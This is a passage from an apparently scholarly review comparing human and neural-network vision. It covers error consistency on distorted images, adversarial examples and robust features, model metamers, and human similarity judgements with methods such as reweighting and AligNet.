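Averaging over many conditions makes the overall scores more reliable. When Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the entire 2021 calculation, people still agreed more with one another than with any network. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because the ranges of neighbouring networks overlapped. On average, about 94% of pairs of networks kept their original order in each bootstrap.

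They also examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, which includes error consistency among its measures. CLIP came first there too, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second. Small differences in the table of networks above, such as that between SWSL's 0.237 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50's 0.240, therefore mean little.

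Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are too easy to keep accuracy that low when observers choose among 16 broad categories, so researchers mostly have to measure shared errors on altered images.

### Ordering distortions by human difficulty

The strength of a distortion is hard to compare across types, because 90 degrees of rotation and a given amount of blur have no common unit. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put 14 of the 17 sets from 2021 on one scale according to how hard people found them. They converted each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distorted set is

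Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u,

where l_d and l_u are people's mean logits on the distorted and undistorted images, and s_u is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. People's mean logit on undistorted images was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduces accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, would score about −4.6.

The scores fell into four groups. In the easiest, people did about as well as on undistorted images, and in the hardest they were guessing. Xu and colleagues focused on the two groups in between, which had mild and severe distortions. They compared people with 31 networks: CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models such as CLIP.

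Alongside error consistency, they measured how often two observers who both get an image wrong give the same wrong answer, again corrected for chance. The two measures can give different results. When contrast was very low, people agreed strongly about which images they could recognise, but their wrong answers had little in common. Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided each network's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

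Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. On mild distortions, they and the CNNs agreed with people more than the vision transformers did. On severe distortions, the vision-language models and vision transformers agreed with people about equally, and the CNNs agreed less. The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and vision transformers, but its abstract and the statistical tests in its results section support the order given here.

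No network agreed with people overall nearly as much as people agreed with each other. On some mild distortions, a few networks agreed with people about wrong answers almost as much as people did with each other, so people and networks are sometimes misled in the same way. But error consistency was still clearly lower between networks and people than between people.

As with shape bias, the effect of language is hard to separate from that of larger training sets, because the CNNs and most of the vision transformers were trained only on ImageNet. Accuracy may also have influenced the networks' ranking, since Xu and colleagues matched the distortions by human difficulty but did not match the networks to people's accuracy. A CNN that can hardly recognise severely blurred images will have a κ near zero with people who still recognise them, whatever features it uses.

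### Shared errors and shared strategies

Even if a network did match people's error consistency, it could be using a different strategy. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which follow different steps but always produce the same list. They therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

In the 2021 data, BagNet-9, the BagNet with 9-pixel windows, had an error consistency (κ) of 0.44 with ResNet-50 on cue-conflict pictures, higher than the 0.331 between people. ResNet-50 can use much larger structures, so the two networks may have made similar errors using different image features. But ResNet-50 may also have relied on tiny patterns in these pictures, and κ can't distinguish between the two explanations.

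Low consistency is ambiguous too. Observers who are guessing also have a κ near zero, so a κ of zero doesn't necessarily imply different strategies, contrary to what Geirhos and colleagues write. In Xu and colleagues' hardest conditions, people's agreement with one another almost disappeared, although they presumably had similar visual systems. A network's consistency with people is therefore informative only when compared with people's consistency with one another on the same images. On the cue-conflict pictures, a network would need a κ of about 0.33, not 1, to agree with people as much as they agree with one another.

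## Adversarial examples and metamers

Blurring a photograph or swapping its texture reveals only the differences between people and networks that researchers thought to look for. Because researchers know every weight in a network, they can also have a program search for images on which it disagrees with people. Some searches produce adversarial examples, which are images changed in ways that people barely notice but that alter the network's answer. Others produce model metamers, which cause the same activity in the network as a photograph but are often unrecognisable to people. Both kinds of search test whether the network shares people's invariances.

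### Finding an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". Given a photograph x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel staying in its valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss measures how far the network's scores are from the label l, and c determines how much the size of the change counts. They tried different values of c until they had a small change that still produced the wrong answer. As in feature visualisation, the program adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights alone.

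Szegedy et al. (2013) searched for small changes to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and found them for every image and network they tried. They made AlexNet classify a range of photographs as "ostrich" by changing the pixels by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

Random changes reduce accuracy far less than adversarial ones. In an experiment with handwritten digits, random noise made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

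In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. In such a sum, many tiny changes can add up to a large effect if they all push the same way. Suppose, for example, that a unit adds up 150,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an adversary shifts every input by 0.004 in the direction of its weight, the sum changes by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by less than 0.02.

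Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools others. In one test by Szegedy and colleagues, images made for one digit network fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never did. Some images even fooled networks trained on entirely different images. This suggests that a network's weaknesses are not just accidents of its own training.

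### Patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claim that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, in new photographs as well as in the training set. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive. On their account, an adversarial change replaces the pattern for one class with the pattern for another, and it transfers to other networks because they have learned similar patterns.

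Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

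With invented numbers, suppose dogs are labeled +1 and cats −1. A score for ear shape averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. A score for a faint speckle averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow bell curves, speckle alone classifies 98% of the images correctly and ear shape alone 84%. If they also vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each score by its average for dogs divided by its variance, which is 1 for ear shape and 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40 for speckle. A typical dog gets a total of 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and the classifier classifies it as a dog because the total is positive.

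If an adversary lowers the speckle score by 0.2, the total becomes 1 − 4 = −3 and the answer becomes "cat", although the ears look the same. Lowering the ear score by 0.2 would leave its average at 0.8, so ear shape is a robust feature and speckle is not. The classifier relies on speckle because it predicts the label better than ear shape does.

To test whether real networks do this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the faint patterns matched the labels:

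1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They changed each training photograph slightly so that the network gave a new class, such as "dog" for a cat.
3. They labelled the changed photograph with the new class. To a person, it was simply a mislabelled cat.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

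In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that every cat became, say, a "dog". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs, in percent.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
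| Changed and relabelled at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed-rule result is more remarkable, because a person who learned from those images would learn to call cats "dogs" and would then get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something about real dogs from pictures in which people see only cats.

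Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these images. We would expect this if adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share patterns.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that some of the visible features had leaked into the labels. If an adversarial change makes a cat slightly more dog-shaped, a network could learn the shape of dogs from thousands of such images. Goh trained a simple classifier using only features that small changes provably can't reverse. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the randomly relabelled images, well above chance, so leakage explains part of that result. Leakage doesn't explain the fixed-rule result, because the classifier reached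 only 6.8% on those images, which is below chance.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten similar networks still answered correctly. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes made by the standard method. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A new network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but one trained on his examples classified only 2.5% correctly. It had instead learned to match the visible objects to their false labels, and it gave 75.9% of the photographs the false label for the object shown.

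Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They point out that Nakkiran's images fit their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the same changes that didn't fool it. They claim that fixing accidental flaws in a network won't be enough while it still relies on predictive patterns that small changes can reverse.

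Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the faint patterns are. They built one training set of mainly robust features and another of mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set by four methods, three of which don't use labels, and added a simple classifier to test what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features reached at least 79% of the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary photographs, whichever method was used. With non-robust features, the figure fell to 31% for the worst method. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

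Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. Their standard is demanding, since a pattern that predicts labels in new photographs is useful for classification even if networks trained without labels don't learn it. But their results do limit the original claim, because they show that a network can succeed without learning the faint patterns that a supervised classifier learns.

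### How far the same changes sway people

Perhaps people ignore these patterns because they can't see them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that our vision may not be sharp enough, or that we can't take in patterns spread across a whole image. Alternatively, people may respond to the patterns, but too weakly to change what they call the object.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* argues that people can often work out how a network classifies an adversarial image. In such experiments, participants choose the label they think a computer would give, and they do better than chance. But some of the changes to the images were conspicuous, covering up to 14% of the pixels. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement with networks was weak and depended heavily on the choice of images and labels. Participants seemed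 to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for such factors.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested changes much closer to the ones that fool networks. In its most informative experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version to make networks answer, for instance, "cat" and the other to make them answer "truck", though the photograph showed neither. They asked some participants which version looked more like a cat and others which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the clearer or less distorted version can't produce the predicted answer to both questions.

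No pixel changed by more than a set limit, which ranged from 2 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across these limits, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At the smallest limit, they chose it 52% of the time. A network that was not used to create the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

The human effect at 2 steps was statistically reliable but small. Cohen's d, the average effect divided by the standard deviation between people, was 0.18, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. If people detected the pattern on some trials and guessed on the rest, a score of 52% would mean they detected it on 4% of trials. The network's 85.3% would correspond to detecting it on 71%.

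Even with alterations of 16 steps, participants made few errors when asked what a single photograph showed. In another experiment, which used brief exposures and alterations of up to 32 steps, error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in a control where the researchers turned the same pattern upside down before adding it. The pattern may have caused some of these extra errors by covering important parts of the object.

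The team designed the alterations to fool several networks at once, which probably favours patterns that networks share over those specific to one network. When people compared alterations made with a transformer and with a CNN, they chose the transformer's version as more like the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges.

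These results show that adversarial patterns influence people's judgments, but much less than they influence networks. People almost always answer according to the visible object, while a pattern that shifts their answers by two percentage points can completely change a network's classification.

### Making a model metamer

The term "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where it means two physically different lights that look the same because they produce the same response in the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activity in one layer as a chosen photograph. If A is the layer's activity for the photograph and A′ its activity for the artificial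 image, the program reduced

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

over 24,000 steps.

In the networks tested, each layer gets its input from the layers before it, so once two images produce the same activity in one layer, all later layers respond to them in the same way. Earlier layers may still respond differently. Researchers can therefore test each layer separately to find out where a network begins to discard information that people need.

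The match is never perfect, so Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if it met two conditions. On three measures, the network activity it produced had to be much closer to the photograph's than expected by chance, based on a million random pairs of images. The network also had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same one of 16 categories.

The team made metamers from 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. As in the cue-conflict experiment, participants saw each image briefly (300 milliseconds here) and then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. People recognised about 89% of ordinary photographs in an earlier laboratory version of the task, and online participants did at least as well.

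If a network has human-like invariances, any image it treats as equivalent to a photograph of a dog should also look like a dog to people. Passing this test proves little, however, because a network that copied its input unchanged from layer to layer would pass without being able to recognise anything.

### Who can recognise the metamers

The first five networks were CNNs and similar designs trained on ImageNet, including some of the best at predicting activity in the visual cortex. Metamers from their early layers looked almost like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. People recognised fewer of the metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. Their wrong answers showed no consistent pattern, so there was no sign that the metamers resembled some other object.

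Feather and colleagues then tested five networks trained on larger image datasets. Recognition again declined in the later layers of every network. One of the five was SWSL, whose errors are more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50's.

The team tested four networks trained without labels to give similar activity for different views of the same photograph, such as two crops of it. People recognised some of these networks' middle-layer metamers better than those of supervised networks, but did about as badly on metamers from the last layers. Training on Stylized-ImageNet makes networks rely much more on shape, but it made no significant difference to how well people recognised the metamers, so texture bias alone doesn't explain why they are unrecognisable.

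Other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across metamers from 219 layers of different networks, people generally recognised the ones that other networks recognised. Each network is thus insensitive to many differences that affect recognition by both people and other networks.

Metamers mostly reveal invariances that are peculiar to one network, whereas adversarial examples that transfer exploit sensitivities that networks share. These invariances can't be necessary for recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, since other networks do that without them. They presumably come from details of a network's design and training that accuracy doesn't constrain. The assumption that equally accurate systems rely on similar representations is therefore doubtful even when both systems are networks.

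Individual people might have invariances that others don't share. Nobody can check this by making metamers for one person, because that would require complete access to the activity and connections in the person's brain. If one person's metamers looked like noise to everyone else, the results for networks would reflect a general property of recognition systems rather than a difference between people and machines. Feather and colleagues doubt this explanation, because changes to a network's training and design can make its metamers much easier for people to recognise.

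### What adversarial training changes

In adversarial training, a program finds the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct label anyway. In symbols, training minimises

E[max_δ loss(x + δ, y)],

where δ is any change within the allowed size. This discourages the network from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse.

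Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect mathematically for two classes whose features follow bell curves. Adversarial training acts as if each feature varied more than it really does, by replacing its variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ becomes smaller as the allowed changes become larger. In the example with cats and dogs, setting 1/λ to 0.1 raises the variance of ear shape from 1 to 1.19 and that of speckle from 0.0025 to 0.117. The weights, which were 1 and 40, become 0.84 and 0.85. Lowering a typical dog's speckle score by 0.2 now leaves its total at about 0.75, so the answer is still "dog". But the classifier has given up most of the benefit of its best clue, and its accuracy on unaltered images falls from 99% to 86%.

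The same team also tested the effect on photographs, using a method much like the one for making metamers. They adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced the same activity as a target photograph in the layer before the output, then gave it the target's label. When they used an adversarially trained network to make these images, a new network trained on them in the ordinary way became fairly resistant to adversarial changes. When they used an ordinary network, the images still looked more like the photographs they had started from, and a new network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. Li and colleagues later found that the resistance in the first case was limited under stronger attacks, so the separation between robust and non-robust features was incomplete.

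Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from all five of their adversarially trained vision networks better than those from ordinary networks. Training on images with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't help. Other networks also recognised the metamers better, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a single network. Still, in every case, people recognised metamers from the late layers less well than natural photographs.

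Metamers from ordinary networks look very noisy, so part of the improvement might have come from smoother images. To check this, the team penalised differences between neighbouring pixels while making metamers for an ordinary AlexNet. This improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did.

Resistance to adversarial changes doesn't seem to explain how recognisable a network's metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31, p = 0.099). The team also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally resistant. One smoothed its activity before reducing the resolution, a standard step in signal processing that prevents fine detail from turning into false patterns. The other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's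 metamers much better, with most of the difference in the middle layers.

Adversarial training makes networks' metamers and errors more human-like, but it also makes the networks somewhat less sensitive to shape and texture. This does not establish whether they use the same regions of an image as people.

### Whether artificial images are a fair test

No camera would produce a late-layer metamer, so it may seem unfair to judge a network by one. Training determines how a network should respond to photographs, but many networks can meet that requirement and still respond differently to noise. Feather and colleagues accept that some disagreement is therefore unsurprising, but they argue that it isn't inevitable, because they reduced it with sensible changes to training and design.

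The objection is strong against the claim that the network recognises photographs of dogs by noise-like patterns, because a metamer shows only that a layer can respond to noise as it does to a dog. A unit might respond to ears in every ordinary photograph and also to some strange pattern that photographs never contain. The unit's behaviour on everyday images could then be quite human-like.

But the objection is much weaker against adversarial examples, which differ from ordinary photographs by a few brightness levels per pixel. The networks in the fixed-rule experiment also succeeded on unaltered photographs, which shows that faint patterns predict the labels of real images. At least some of the difference between people and networks therefore applies to photographs they classify equally accurately.

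Feather and colleagues also consider whether the brain needs invariant representations. It might represent an object's identity and its pose as separate directions in the same pattern of activity, so that it can recognise a dog from any angle without discarding information about the angle. Training a network only to name objects does not require it to keep information about pose. If this is right, the late layers of these networks may be unlike human vision partly because the networks are trained on only one task, and training them on several might reduce the difference.

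All the networks in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how the largest models of 2025 and 2026 would do on either test. Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies in which networks trained on more images were harder to fool, which suggests that adversarial examples may have become less of a problem. There is less reason to expect the same improvement with metamers. Larger training sets make networks better at recognising unfamiliar images such as sketches and silhouettes, but among the 26 networks that Feather and colleagues compared, those that did this better did not have more recognisable metamers.

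## Whether people and networks find the same objects similar

A network could name every photograph correctly and still group objects in ways that people find strange, such as treating a lizard as more similar to a lettuce than to a dog. Its accuracy depends only on keeping the classes apart. Researchers therefore compare people's similarity judgements with the distances between objects in a network's representation. They mostly use ordinary photographs, which largely avoids the objection that the images are artificial.

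### The odd one out

The largest collection of such judgements comes from an odd-one-out task in which Hebart and colleagues showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was least like the other two. The photographs come from THINGS, a set of 1,854 kinds of object that people can easily name. Hebart and colleagues published 1.46 million answers in 2020, and *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes an enlarged set of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people.

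People easily agree that a candelabra doesn't belong with a cat and a dog, but there is no obvious odd one out among a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues gave the same 1,000 triplets to many people and calculated from their disagreements that no model could match more than about 67% of individual answers. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and guessing would match one answer in three.

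Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, gave the task to a wide range of networks. An image classifier can't say which object doesn't belong, but its representation implies an answer. For each pair of images in a triplet, the team calculated the cosine similarity of the two activity patterns,

s(x, y) = Σₖ xₖyₖ / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖),

where xₖ and yₖ are the activities of unit k for the two images and ‖x‖ = √(Σₖ xₖ²). The pair with the highest similarity belongs together, and the remaining image is the odd one out.

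Suppose a layer has just two units, one responding to animals and the other to green surfaces, and that a green lizard produces the activity (1, 3), a brown dog (3, 0) and a lettuce (0, 3). The lizard's cosine similarity is 9 / (√10 × 3) = 0.95 with the lettuce and 3 / (√10 × 3) = 0.32 with the dog, and the dog and the lettuce have a similarity of 0. The lizard and the lettuce are the most similar pair, so the dog is the network's odd one out, while most people would presumably pick the lettuce.

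### What training changes

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.099) between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its agreement with people about which objects are similar. Larger networks agreed with people no more than smaller ones did. Networks with different designs but the same training agreed with people to about the same degree, although their ImageNet accuracies varied considerably.

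ResNet-50 networks agreed with people to quite different degrees depending on their training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people more than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did, even though those three were more accurate on ImageNet. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to produce similar activity for two views of one photograph and different activity for different photographs, whereas the other three learn without that contrast between photographs.

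Training data also seemed to matter. On triplets where people are very consistent, ImageNet networks still made many errors. Networks trained on images with text made almost none, and the same was true of a transformer trained on JFT-3B, a much larger collection of labelled images. EcoSet, a dataset with a more natural choice of images, was meant to produce networks closer to human perception than ImageNet does, but networks trained on it agreed with people less.

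The evidence about data is weaker than the evidence about objectives, because the networks with more data also differed in other ways. But the main results held for two other sets of judgements. For each set, 20 people arranged photographs on a screen, placing similar ones close together. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* notes that other comparisons with human behaviour and brain recordings have also often found that data and objectives matter more than design or size.

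### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Networks and people disagree most about broad categories. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) found an early sign of this in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. They collected 428,400 0-to-10 similarity ratings for pairs of photographs from six sets of 120: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Similarities in the last hidden layer of VGG, the best network they tested, explained 58% of the variation in people's ratings for animals but only 19% for furniture.

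Even for animals, the network's similarities lacked a structure that people's ratings had, with distinct groups nested within larger ones. When the researchers grouped the animals by the network's similarities anyway, primates ended up with four-legged animals, and small land animals with sea creatures.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, broke similarity down into separate dimensions, some visual, such as colour, and others semantic, such as being an animal. Semantic dimensions dominated people's judgements, while visual ones dominated in the networks. People could interpret many of the networks' dimensions. A direct comparison showed that these matched human dimensions only approximately, although they often seemed the same, because they represented their apparent properties less consistently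 than the human dimensions did.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested broad and fine distinctions separately. They collected a set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets show objects from very different categories, some show objects from the same category, and others test whether observers can tell where one category ends and another begins. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the majority answer among people. The row for people compares each person's answer with the majority answer among the others who saw the triplet.

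| | Broad categories | Fine distinctions | Class boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |
| Original networks | 36.1 to 57.4 | 46.0 to 62.9 | 70.4 to 93.7 |
| Networks after AligNet training | 65.7 to 68.6 | 58.9 to 62.9 | up to 93.2 |

A supervised transformer, ViT-B, had the lowest score on broad categories, 36.1%, which is hardly better than guessing. At class boundaries, supervised classifiers did about as well as people, and the larger ViT-L scored 93.7%. (The last row belongs to an experiment described below.)

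This pattern fits how classifiers learn. The usual error measure depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so mistaking a lizard for a lettuce counts no more than mistaking it for a dog. Training therefore does little to group all the animals together. In the original ViT-B, lizards were represented close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

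DINOv2, which learns without labels, had the best original score on broad categories, 57.4%. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about the same as the better vision networks or slightly higher, so learning from language had not removed the difference between networks and people, at least in models of that generation.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people know about objects rather than from how they see them. People group dogs and fish together, even though they don't look alike, because they know that both are animals. A network trained only on photographs has had less opportunity to learn this. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) studied rocks, for which such knowledge is less useful. They used people's ratings of how visually similar 360 photographs of rocks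 are to arrange the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with similar ones close together. They made another such space for each network, then rotated and scaled the networks' spaces to match the human one.

The dimensions of lightness, grain size and shininess that people perceive in rocks had clear counterparts in every type of network, including an ordinary ResNet-50. The red-to-green dimension had a clear counterpart only in some networks. The correlation between the human and network versions of that dimension was 0.01 for ResNet-50 and 0.09 for a version of CLIP, but 0.75 for the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Networks may share more of people's purely visual dimensions than their odd-one-out scores suggest, though rocks are a narrow range of objects to test this on.

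### Reweighting the features

A network can have the features that people use but weight them differently. In the example, one of the layer's two units represents an animal feature. If we multiply that unit's activity by 4, the lizard becomes (4, 3), the dog becomes (12, 0) and the lettuce stays (0, 3). The lizard's similarity is now 48 / (5 × 12) = 0.8 with the dog and 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6 with the lettuce, so the lettuce becomes the odd one out.

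Peterson and colleagues applied this idea to VGG's features. They modelled the similarity of images i and j as

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ,

where fᵢₖ is the activity of unit k for image i and wₖ is the unit's weight, and chose the weights that best predicted people's ratings. VGG's layer has 4,096 units, enough to fit almost any set of ratings by chance, so they penalised large weights and tested the result on ratings they had held back. The table shows the percentage of variation in the ratings that the network explained.

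| | Original features | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new images | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58 | 84 | 74 | 90 |
| Automobiles | 51 | 79 | 58 | 83 |
| Fruits | 27 | 53 | 36 | 57 |
| Furniture | 19 | 67 | 35 | 65 |
| Vegetables | 27 | 52 | 35 | 62 |
| Mixed | 37 | 72 | 54 | 70 |

For new pairs, reweighting raised the average from 37% to 68% and restored almost all of the missing groups of animals. But the images in these pairs had already appeared in other pairs during fitting. For images not used in fitting, the average was only 49%, so about 60% of the gain disappeared.

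The weights also depended on the kind of object. Weights fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variation for animals, compared with 58% for the original features. Peterson and colleagues report that weights fitted to five sets together worked well on the sixth, but these scores look odd. The score for fruits, 63%, is higher than the reliability of people's own ratings of fruits.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used a more flexible method on the odd-one-out task. They replaced each activity pattern x with Wx, where W is a square matrix, so each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones. They fitted W to one group of objects and tested it on others. Agreement with people rose substantially, reaching 60% to 61.5% for the best networks, which had learned from images with text or from JFT-3B.

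That score is below both the noise ceiling of 67% and the 64% reached by a statistical model fitted directly to people's answers. The image-and-text networks had trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images but scored about the same, so the team doubted that more data alone would close the gap. The fitted networks were good at recovering some concepts that people use, such as food and animals, but worse with sport and royalty. The correlation between agreement with people and ImageNet accuracy was still only 0.222.

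### Teaching networks the human arrangement

A map fitted to the last layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead retrained whole networks to arrange images as people do. This normally requires far more human judgements than anyone can collect, so they had one network imitate people and produce the rest. Their method, AligNet, has four steps:

1. They took a large image-and-text network, SigLIP, as the teacher and fitted a linear map to its features so that it reproduced people's THINGS answers, including how divided people were on each triplet. A penalty kept the map close to a uniform rescaling, to preserve fine distinctions.
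2. They ran ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar activity. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each triplet of images i, j and k, they used the teacher's similarities S to calculate how likely each pair was to be the most similar one. For i and j, this is exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all three pairs, where τ controls how decisive the probabilities are.
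4. They adjusted the weights of other networks, the students, until the students' probabilities were close to the teacher's. A second penalty kept the weights near their original values.

On broad categories, every student scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, above the 61.9% for people. A network that has learned the typical answer can match the majority more often than a typical person does, because one person's answers also reflect individual preferences and lapses of attention. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the students judge similarity better than people. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Its correlation with the time people took to answer broad triplets rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

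In 32 of 40 tests, the new arrangement also made the networks better at learning a class from a single labelled photograph. All of the networks improved when the test images showed different subtypes from the training images. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

Making the networks more human-like improved their performance. The argument from accuracy is the reverse, that high accuracy implies human-like structure, but earlier networks had reached human accuracy on ImageNet without a human-like arrangement of broad categories. Some of the improvement may have come from learning from a strong teacher rather than from the human judgements, but the judgements do seem to explain the better agreement with people. When an AligNet network disagreed with a comparison network that lacked the human correction, every participant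 in a further experiment sided more often with the AligNet network.

### Whether the human structure was already there

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a network that matches human similarity judgments only after they adjust its features to fit human data. The human-like structure might have come from the network or from the adjustment.

There is good evidence that fitting alone can't create the structure. When Peterson and colleagues shuffled VGG's features among the images and refitted the weights, the network explained no more than 1% of the variation. They also had 2,880 people learn to sort new photographs into categories formed from the similarities. Reweighting made the categories easier to learn when the features came from VGG, but harder when they came from older, hand-designed methods. The map that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues fitted to THINGS also improved agreement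 with the two sets of judgements that people made by arranging photographs on a screen.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether the score after fitting can identify the network most like people. They used 4.5 million THINGS answers to fit a full matrix W to each of 20 networks. For a network with 1,000 units in its last layer, W has a million adjustable numbers. Several networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none did significantly better than all the others.

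They then ran simulations in which one fitted network generated artificial answers, with as much random variation as people's answers have, and fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch. The network that had generated the answers should have predicted them best. With a few thousand triplets, it did so in fewer than 20% of simulations, where chance would be 5%. The success rate was still below 50% with 100,000 triplets and did not reach 80% even with 4.2 million.

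The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 was often wrongly identified as the source of answers that another network had generated. Networks whose distances had changed most during fitting tended to be the hardest to identify. Giving every network the same number of features didn't make the right one easier to identify. Less flexible fitting did, but it made predictions of real human answers worse.

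This is a strong objection to ranking networks by their fitted scores, and the problem is worse with real data because the human visual system is not among the candidates. But the simulation doesn't show that the networks lack the information people use. Together, the results suggest that the information is often in the network but arranged differently.

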